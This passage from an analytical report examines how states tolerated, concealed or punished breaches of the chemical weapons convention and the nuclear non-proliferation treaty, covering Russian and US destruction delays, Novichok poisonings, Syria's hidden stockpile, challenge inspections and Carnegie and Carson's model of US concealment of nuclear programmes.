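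Neither government hid this, and neither seems to have wanted to keep the weapons. Russia was short of money and started large-scale destruction only in December 2002, with foreign help. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed incineration. Congress told the army to look for other methods, and federal law barred the army from moving the weapons to plants in other states.

In December 2011 the other members, expecting the breach, told the owners that would miss the deadline to finish as soon as possible, set a completion date, report regularly and accept visits from the Executive Council. They did not extend the deadline, which the treaty did not allow, or declare anyone in violation. The vote was 101 to 1. Iran voted against, arguing that the United States was simply in breach.

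Russia finished destroying its declared stocks on 27 September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years late. In its April 2023 compliance report, the U.S. State Department stated that the United States had destroyed over 98.71 per cent of its main category of weapons, which left at most about 360 tonnes. It also described the country as "in compliance with all of its obligations" on arms control. That description is generous, since the deadline had passed a decade earlier, and it relies on the arrangement of 2011.

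*Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's article on who should judge arms control violations, puts missed deadlines in the mildest class of breach, alongside incomplete data and unpaid contributions. The outcome supports this, since members knew about the delays and tolerated them, and none kept its own weapons in response. India and South Korea had already destroyed theirs. OPCW inspectors at the destruction plants allowed the other members to see that the American and Russian stocks were shrinking. Tolerating delays is much riskier when outsiders cannot measure progress.

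The delay did have political consequences. When Russia destroyed its last declared chemical munitions, President Vladimir Putin complained that the United States was not meeting its obligations.

### Novichok

Just over five months later, on 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed from the 1970s. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the agent. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification, but the organisation had no mandate to say who had used the agent. Britain charged officers of Russian military intelligence, and Russia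 denied involvement.

People outside Russia had long known about the Novichok work. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the agents, described the programme in a newspaper in 1992. The Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. Russia did not include the agents in its declaration to the OPCW. German media reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and shared the findings with allies. After Mirzayanov published a memoir that included chemical structures, the State Department told American diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing the book with other delegations and to claim little knowledge of the subject, according to a cable that WikiLeaks released.

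The instruction looks like tolerated noncompliance, but it may have had an innocent purpose. Open discussion would have drawn attention to formulas that were not yet on the treaty's lists, and a would-be poisoner could also have read the book. Knowing about Soviet research also did not mean knowing that Russia still had the agents after it joined the convention. Britain's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, wrote to NATO in April 2018 that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. He did not say when Britain had learned this, so his letter does not show whether Britain had tolerated a breach or had only just found one.

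The exemption for protective work also gave Russia a way to respond to the accusation. Moscow suggested that the poison could have come from a Western defence laboratory, and in May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a Czech military institute had made a small amount of a similar agent for testing in 2017. Such work is legal within the limits. The Czech work did not explain how the poison reached Skripal's front door, but it helped Russia confuse the debate about who was responsible.

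More than twenty countries together expelled about 150 Russian officials. In November 2019 the members added families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists, and Russia joined the consensus. The change brought these agents under the rules on declarations and quantities, though using them as poison was already illegal.

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his samples, and French, Swedish and OPCW tests confirmed this. The European Union and Britain put sanctions on six Russians and on the institute where Mirzayanov had worked. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia under a convention procedure that gave it ten days to answer. Russia denied the allegations and sent questions back. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to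 win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council.

If Russia was responsible for both poisonings, as Western governments believe, the response to the first did not prevent the second. The punishment may have been too light, and the planners may also not have expected anyone to identify the poison. Navalny fell ill inside Russia, and foreign laboratories could test him only because his family and supporters got him to Berlin.

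### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, three weeks after rockets spread sarin over Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The attack killed roughly 1,400 people, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile of 1,300 tonnes (Middle East Online, *Syria unveils plan to eliminate Assad's chemical weapons*). Ships took the chemicals out of the country during a civil war. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other members then destroyed all the declared chemicals removed in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

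The inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 they raised 26 issues about the declaration, some of which involved large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. By 2026 they had resolved seven. The OPCW sent its members a report every month, 152 of them by May 2026, and regularly told them that it could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete.

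Meanwhile the attacks continued. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The convention's members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by giving the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, its own investigators with the power to name the attacker.

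Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts that in April 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The Executive Council reasoned that a government that uses sarin after supposedly declaring and destroying all its chemical weapons must have kept some. In July 2020 it gave Syria ninety days to declare what it still had, account for the weapons used at Ltamenah and settle the open issues, but Syria did none of these things.

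In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. According to the Oman Observer, 87 countries voted in favour, 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained. Newsday noted that no member had received this penalty before. The penalty was light, since Syria stayed in the convention and could still attend meetings and submit papers. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic". A government willing to gas its own towns was unlikely to change course to regain its voting rights.

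Some states took harsher measures outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and a year later the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that, but by then Assad had also won back most of the areas where his forces had used gas. The strikes did not make him correct the declaration.

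Most of the other members did not tolerate Syria's violation, since they investigated, voted and imposed a penalty. Russia did tolerate it, and could shield Syria in the Security Council. The convention lets members refer grave cases to the UN, as Ifft explains, but the OPCW cannot impose a much harsher penalty by itself. Every state that could have forced Syria to comply either opposed doing so or did not think it was worth a larger war.

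### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Four days later the OPCW's then Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Executive Council that Syria had never declared its full programme (OPCW, 2024). The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, invited the inspectors in. By October 2025 the OPCW said the government had provided "unfettered access to sites and personnel" (OPCW, 2025).

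Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme, and it had visited just over 20 by May 2026. The new government was willing to host inspectors, but the work was still difficult. Security threats forced the inspectors to leave on 17 March, and they did not resume their visits until the spring. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the Syrians had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation.

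In May 2026 a team searching sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026), Global Issues' account of the Security Council meeting on the discovery. Britain called the discovery further proof that Assad had intended to deceive. France thought the finds were only beginning to reveal how much Syria had hidden. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

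Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to add the newly found weapons and sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Sixty-seven members sponsored the decision. DW reports that the OPCW justified it by citing "a significant change in circumstances". Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open, and Syria had not met the conditions the members had set in 2021. To allow the restoration anyway, the members had voted in November 2025 to let the Council take account of progress, adding that the decision set no precedent.

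When members lifted the penalty, the offender was in exile and the state's new rulers were helping to uncover the weapons. Continuing to punish them would have given the next government to inherit a secret arsenal a reason not to disclose it. It is reasonable to object that a penalty loses force if members lift it before the offender has met the terms, but the Council kept some control. On the same day, it approved a plan for verifying destruction at one site and arrangements for inspecting two storage facilities.

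Destruction began soon afterwards. In August, OPCW teams verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the newly found aerial bombs, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the members in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first such destruction in a decade, according to Reuters (*Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026). On 23 November, a Syrian minister told the members that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, which he called a historic turning point (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

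### Challenge inspections

The convention provides for challenge inspections, which are designed to deal with hidden stocks. Any member may demand one at any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The requesting government tells the Director-General where it wants inspectors to go and what breach it suspects. The Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Most bodies instead require the accuser to win a majority before an investigation can start.

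The OPCW must give the host at least twelve hours' notice before the inspection team lands. The host then has 36 hours from the team's arrival to take it to the edge of the site. While the two sides negotiate the exact perimeter, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles as they leave. They must get inside within 108 hours of landing and may then stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Under rules called managed access, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Afterwards the Council reviews the findings and considers whether the accuser abused the procedure and should pay for the inspection.

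No member has requested a challenge inspection in 29 years, partly because of the timing. The host may have about five days between the first notice and inspectors entering, which is too little time to dismantle a factory but plenty to hide a small stock. The poison used in Salisbury fitted in a perfume bottle. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would certainly present that as proof of innocence, even though it would not be. Ifft makes the general point that international bodies asked to help prove a violation will sometimes end up helping the accused.

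A useful inspection request also has to name the right building, which may expose the spy or satellite that found it. And the accused country can retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Russian inspectors' visits to Pfizer's plants in the 1990s had already shown how uncomfortable that could be. US negotiators had once proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime", but in 1998 the United States passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an example other governments almost certainly noticed.

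In the actual disputes, members had alternatives to challenge inspections. Britain and Germany asked the OPCW to test samples from victims on their own soil, which did not require Russia's consent. In Syria, the decisions of 2013 already obliged the government to admit inspectors to any site that another member identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted, so a challenge inspection would have added little. The inspectors lacked honest cooperation from the government and reliable information about where to look.

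Disuse has probably made the tool harder to use, because a first request would now be a diplomatic event in itself. It may still deter states from building large production lines, since a rival could send inspectors within days, but nobody can count how many have been deterred.

### Declared stocks and hidden ones

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of it. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapon under international inspection. But the figure counts only what governments chose to declare, and most of it belonged to states that had already decided to disarm.

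The inspectors have a weaker record with states that wanted to keep some of their weapons. Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, but left out several hundred filled shells and some other munitions. The new authorities reported them after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. In both Libya and Syria, outsiders could see the hidden weapons only after the government fell. In Syria the inspectors had at least worked out before then that the government's account of its weapons was wrong. That was an achievement for verification, although it led to no disarmament for more than a decade.

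Hidden stocks were also much smaller than declared ones, as far as anyone knows, and this limited the harm they could do. After 2014 Syrian forces still had some sarin, but most of the attacks that investigators attributed to them used chlorine, an industrial chemical that no treaty could take away and that kills far fewer people. The deadliest attack after Syria joined the convention, at Khan Shaykhun, killed around ninety people, compared with roughly 1,400 at Ghouta. The lower toll may partly reflect luck, weather or fear of American missiles, but Syrian forces could have killed many more people if they had still had 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 working production facilities.

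Russia is harder to judge on this scale. It destroyed 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the convention, and a state would need many tonnes of nerve gas to fight a war with it. But murdering a defector takes very little, and no inspection system yet devised could be guaranteed to find such a small amount.

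## Nuclear weapons: violations the United States chose to conceal

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any. The NPT only requires the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith and sets no limit on their arsenals, whereas the chemical weapons treaty limits each exempt producer to one tonne of agent.

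Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. Until 1991 they inspected almost only sites that governments had declared, so finding secret programmes was mostly left to intelligence services. The United States had the best intelligence services and often knew about a violation well before most other governments. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines why a government that wanted the ban to survive would keep such knowledge to itself.

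### Why an enforcer might stay silent

Carnegie and Carson agree with the usual view that publicity often strengthens a ban, because it shames violators and assures everyone else that they will hear about cheating. But they describe two ways in which publicity can also cause *reactive violations*. In the "threat" mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy is building a bomb and builds one to defend itself. In the "pessimism" mechanism, a state learns that others are breaking the rule and getting away with it, and concludes that the consequences of breaking it would be milder than it had thought. This second mechanism can affect even distant countries. Similarly, research on drinking and tax evasion has found that people who learn how common an offence is may become more willing to commit it.

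Their game has three players: a possible violator, an enforcer and a third state.

1. The possible violator decides whether to start a weapons programme. Some states want the bomb much more than others do, and the third state does not know which kind it faces.
2. The enforcer sees the programme and knows how severely it could punish it.
3. The enforcer either publicises the breach or conceals it.
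4. If the enforcer publicises it, the violator can give up and escape punishment, or carry on and accept it.
5. The third state, which knows only what the enforcer has published, decides whether to build weapons too.

The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply and, all else equal, slightly prefers not to conceal breaches. Suppose the third state would build weapons only if it knew that the violator had them. If the violator would give up under pressure, the enforcer should publicise the breach, since both states then comply. If the violator would carry on, the enforcer should conceal the breach, since publicity would lead the third state to build weapons too. When the third state would not react to the news, concealment has no benefit, so the enforcer publicises the breach even if it expects the violator to carry on.

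As an illustration with invented numbers, the third state values keeping the rule at 6 and having a bomb at 4, so it normally complies. If the violator has a bomb, the value to the third state of having one too rises by 5 to 9, so it prefers a bomb to compliance. The enforcer scores 10 for each of the two states that complies and loses 1 if it conceals a breach.

| Situation | Enforcer's score if it publicises | Enforcer's score if it conceals |
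|---|---|---|
| Violator would give up | 20 | 9 |
| Violator would carry on, third state would not react | 10 | 9 |
| Violator would carry on, third state would arm | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, the enforcer's success leaves the third state with 6 when it could have had 9, because nobody told it that it was in danger.

Concealment also works only if the third state finds the enforcer's silence reassuring. With these numbers, the third state gains 2 by complying if the other state is innocent and loses 3 if it is not, so it complies as long as it puts the chance of a hidden bomb below 40 per cent. Suppose it thinks that 30 per cent of states in the violator's position would start a programme, and that the enforcer could reverse half of those and would conceal the rest. After hearing nothing, it puts the chance of a hidden bomb at 15 in 85, or about 18 per cent, and complies. If it thinks that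 60 per cent would start one, the chance rises to 30 in 70, or about 43 per cent, and it arms. An enforcer known to conceal breaches can therefore lead a state to arm in response to a violation that never happened. Carnegie and Carson draw the same conclusion, and add that the enforcer cannot credibly promise to publish everything, because it will want to break that promise whenever it finds a breach it cannot reverse.

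The mathematics supports the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism. The model assumes that a state's reward for complying does not depend on how many others comply, so the third state reacts only because it needs to defend itself. Support for the pessimism mechanism comes from the verbal argument and the historical documents.

### Thirteen cases

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson looked for states that had secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the norm against them formed in the late 1960s and had not yet openly tested or announced one. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents were still classified, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other governments did. That left twelve countries and thirteen cases, because they counted Iraq twice, before and after 1990.

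They then used declassified American records to determine whether American officials expected each violator to comply if pressed, how likely reactive violations were, and whether the United States publicised what it knew. The coding of expected compliance rests on what officials believed at the time, whether or not they were right. For reactive violations, they rated the regional danger as high if officials expected more than one other state to react, medium for one and low for none. They also rated the ban as fragile until 1978, stronger until 1990 and strong after that, and counted the overall risk as high if either the regional danger or the danger to the ban was high. Publicity includes telling other governments in private and authorised leaks to newspapers, as well as public accusations.

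| | Officials expected compliance | Officials did not expect compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of reactive violations** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk of reactive violations** | Publicised: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

All thirteen cases fit the prediction, although the paper concedes that the United States had other sufficient reasons to conceal Pakistan's programme. The paper also shows officials reasoning along much the same lines as the model. A CIA study of December 1975 recommended delaying "successive nuclear debuts" and predicted that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, other states would be reacting to a suspicion rather than a certainty.

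### Israel and the understanding of 1969

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified papers. It had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but Israeli and American officials disagreed about what that meant. In November 1968, during talks on the sale of F-4 Phantom jets, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said a state introduced a weapon only by testing it or acknowledging it in public. Paul Warnke, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, thought having all the parts was enough. The sale went through, and each side kept its own interpretation.

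In February 1969 Warnke urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel. In the debate that followed, the State Department and the Pentagon both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and halt its weapons programme, but they disagreed on whether to threaten to withhold the Phantoms (Burr and Cohen 2014). The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted to be tough from the start. Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned in July that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it.

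Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, still thought that month that the jets might give the United States some leverage, but he doubted that the country could stop the programme. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that if Israel's bomb became an established fact, Egypt and Syria would ask Moscow for a nuclear guarantee and might later seek their own weapons. A State Department paper warned that other countries able to build a bomb would be less likely to sign the new treaty. Both mechanisms in Carnegie and Carson's theory therefore appear in the files.

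Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, so when Packard and Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson met Rabin on 29 July to ask about Israel's intentions, they had nothing to threaten him with. On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible, and that in return Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT.

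The White House then ended the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June 1970 one of those officials was still trying to schedule a visit. When a congressman asked in 1975 what the State Department knew, the department would not tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

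The secret was never well kept. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and in July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Officials had expected leaks, but they hoped to preserve enough doubt that other governments would not feel forced to respond, and to delay further arsenals by at least five to ten years.

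Carnegie and Carson classify Israel as unlikely to comply, and it may well have refused whatever the United States did. But Nixon never tried the strongest pressure his officials proposed, withholding Phantom jets, and Burr and Cohen conclude that ruling this out left the United States "with no leverage whatsoever". An American decision therefore helped make Israel's programme hard to reverse. Nixon was also lukewarm about enforcing the NPT, and in February 1969 he told officials not to plan any pressure on countries to sign or ratify it. Carnegie and Carson reply that his support for the treaty grew with time and that he kept the secret anyway.

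### South Korea in 1975

South Korea, another American ally in a dangerous region, also began its programme in the ban's early years. President Park Chung-hee started it in secret in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reports that by late 1974 American officials had learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. An American official later told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

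American officials saw that a South Korean violation could provoke others. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House memorandum from the summer of 1975, Lodal and Elliott warned Kissinger that North Korea would press its allies for a similar capability and that a South Korean bomb "could tip the balance on proliferation in Japan". Unlike in Israel's case, officials expected pressure to work, because the United States was South Korea's military protector and largest trading partner, and South Korea needed American loans to build reactors. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach.

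Officials also lobbied South Korea's suppliers. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, insisted that it join the NPT, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. France was willing to let the reprocessing deal be cancelled if someone reimbursed the French company, which had spent about $4 million.

In September South Korea's acting foreign minister refused to cancel the French plant. He said it was for research and that Japan was doing the same without having ratified the treaty. American officials then proposed warning South Korea that it would lose $249 million in credits for a reactor, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. South Korea dropped the plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA study reviewed in Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Some historians think Park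 was willing to give up the programme all along and was holding out for better terms.

This case clearly shows an enforcer finding and reversing a violation, but it is a less clear example of publicity. Carnegie and Carson count it as one because the United States consulted nuclear suppliers and because senior officials spoke to the *New York Times*. Yet Burr describes the campaign as quiet diplomacy, and Lodal and Elliott listed public disclosure among its risks. The United States mainly consulted Canada and France, not the governments whose reaction it feared. The game has no separate move for private pressure, which worked here. Britain and the United States also tried private pressure over the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1990, when they had much less leverage over its managers.

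### Pakistan, India and the price of an ally

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States sent weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. It also gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid between 1981 and 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*. American law barred aid to countries that imported uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards, as Pakistan had, so Congress had to grant an exemption.

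In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" of secret nuclear purchases. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* points out that publicizing the purchases could have endangered US aid to Pakistan. That December Reagan asked Zia not to assemble or test a device, transfer the technology, violate safeguards, or reprocess fuel without safeguards. His requests did not cover uranium enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb. In 1984 Reagan added a limit on enrichment, and Pakistan exceeded it.

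In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that they could make a convincing case that it did not. In July 1987 American authorities arrested a Pakistani-born businessman, Arshed Pervez, for trying to buy nuclear materials illegally. The agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, wanted to cut aid because he thought anything less would look like "business as usual", according to the National Security Archive (2013). Reagan continued the aid and in January 1988 waived the sanctions that the case would have triggered.

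According to Pressler (1995), the senator behind the amendment, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify Pakistan in 1990, and the United States held back 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, but the timing suggests that for most of the 1980s the war in Afghanistan mattered more to American policy than the danger of reactive violations.

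Concealment could have done little to stop India from reacting. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, which draws on American documents, argues that India was well aware of Pakistan's nuclear work throughout the 1970s and 1980s. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that American officials worried in those years that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear sites. Congress had the most to learn from publicity, and it could have stopped American aid to Pakistan.

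India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. This was a clear reactive violation, and nobody could have hidden the tests. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries, as its law required. By October Congress had let the president waive many of them for a year, and it later let him waive them indefinitely (Congressional Research Service, 1999).

India then went from being punished to receiving special treatment. In 2005 President George W. Bush, who saw India as a partner and a counterweight to China, agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with it. India agreed to separate its civilian and military reactors and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's first nuclear explosion in 1974, exempted India from its rule against selling to states that had not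 accepted full inspections. India did not have to give up its weapons or sign the NPT. Miller and Scheinman had argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that the three countries outside the treaty needed to take a fuller part in the non-proliferation system, and the deal did bring more Indian reactors under inspection. It also made India something close to an exempt producer, decades after it had broken the norm.

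### How well the theory holds up

Carnegie and Carson's theory correctly predicts all thirteen cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they also coded the cases themselves, and several codings could have gone the other way. The claim that officials publicise low-risk breaches even when they cannot reverse them is supported only by Argentina and Brazil, two neighbours with closely linked programmes. Carnegie and Carson rated the regional danger there as medium, since each country might have provoked the other. If they had rated the risk as high when only one other state might react, instead of requiring two, the theory would have predicted concealment and been wrong in both cases. In their defence, the two countries had been talking since 1967, and American analysts saw rivalry between them but little open hostility.

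India is also an odd case because it openly detonated a nuclear device in 1974, calling it a peaceful explosion. The United States could at most conceal what came after.

A simpler explanation is that Washington protected its friends. According to a review of Or Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, the book shows that the United States put strategic and commercial interests first when it made informal deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, tolerating their programmes as long as they did not test. Carnegie and Carson answer that India and Iraq were not American allies. South Korea and Taiwan also count against the explanation, because they were close partners and the United States still stopped them. But the United States backed Iraq against Iran for much of the 1980s and went to war with it in 1991. Its shift from concealing Iraq's violations to publicising them therefore fits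 the change in relations as well as it fits Carnegie and Carson's theory.

*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) found that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb before it tolerated their weapons. When prevention failed, it tried to prevent tests and further steps. This supports the idea that officials concealed what they could not reverse. It is also compatible with the alliance explanation, because it is harder for the United States to threaten an ally it needs.

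A different objection is that Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and South Africa joined only in 1991, so their programmes broke a norm but not a legal obligation. Of the five concealed programmes, only Iraq's violated the treaty. Carnegie and Carson reply that governments treated the ban on new arsenals as universal from about 1967, and that American officials thought programmes outside the treaty could determine whether it succeeded or failed. They also note that the United States publicised the programmes of Argentina, Brazil and Algeria, which were not members at the time, but concealed the programme of Iraq, which was.

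The reply works for the study's question, since a neighbour's bomb is just as dangerous whether or not the neighbour signed a treaty. It is less useful for judging what a treaty can survive. The four states outside the treaty never broke a promise made in exchange for the benefits of membership, and the IAEA had no duty to look for their weapons. The study therefore contains only one example of the United States hiding a treaty member's breach from the other members, and that case led to the biggest reform of the inspection system.

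### Inspections before and after Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, and checked the material it had declared, while scientists worked on weapons in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors were not especially careless, since the IAEA had never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious undeclared site anywhere. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the agency, compared the IAEA of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". According to one assessment quoted by Carnegie and Carson, if a state seized its declared nuclear fuel, the agency could be sure only of noticing within six months, which might have been too late for a country with a short breakout time.

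After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA's members then confirmed its power to demand special inspections, and the agency began to use intelligence from governments. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some that a government has not declared as nuclear sites.

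Governments had been reluctant to share intelligence because doing so could expose their sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019) found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Sharing also makes it harder for one government to keep another country's violation secret, though it can still choose what to share.

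The new system found breaches more often than it reversed them. In 1993 the IAEA used American satellite photographs to demand access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then suspended its withdrawal and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Carnegie and Carson list North Korea among the states that American officials expected to comply, so the officials were sometimes badly wrong.

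An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002, and IAEA inspections then found that Iran had breached its obligations. The agency can only report such breaches. The Security Council imposed sanctions over them, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States had restored its sanctions. In June 2025 Israel, which has never admitted IAEA inspectors to Dimona, bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the inspectors had been visiting, and the United States then bombed Iranian sites too.

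### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The ban has worked much better than Kennedy feared, even though some countries were known to be defying it for most of its existence.

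Concealment did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American security guarantees kept several countries from wanting a bomb, and the cost and difficulty of building one deterred others. Three of the five countries whose programmes the United States concealed still have nuclear weapons, compared with one of the eight in the cases it publicised. Officials mostly publicised breaches that they already expected to reverse, so this difference does not show that publicity works better.

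No one can know what Arab governments would have done if Nixon had announced Israel's bomb in 1969. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, when hardly anyone still doubted that Israel had nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons at some point despite the official silence. The secrecy may have given the new treaty some time, roughly as the officials had hoped, but their files contain evidence only of that hope, not of whether the secrecy worked.

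The damage to trust is easier to see. Carnegie and Carson suggest, as a plausible reading rather than a finding, that governments strengthened the IAEA after 1991 partly because they had learned that the United States had hidden Iraq's progress from them. Israel's arsenal has caused a longer-lasting grievance. In 1995 Arab states agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely only alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2015 a review conference ended without agreement after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on such a zone. By then Arab diplomats had known about Israel's bomb for decades, and their objection was to selective enforcement.

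## Moratoria in biology: gain-of-function research and gene-edited babies

Weapons treaties bind governments, but most restraints on biology research apply to scientists directly, through funding agencies, national laws and the opinion of their colleagues. Between 2014 and 2017 the US government withheld money from experiments it expected to make certain viruses more dangerous. In the same period most scientists and many governments held that nobody should yet make a baby from a genetically edited embryo, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, did so.

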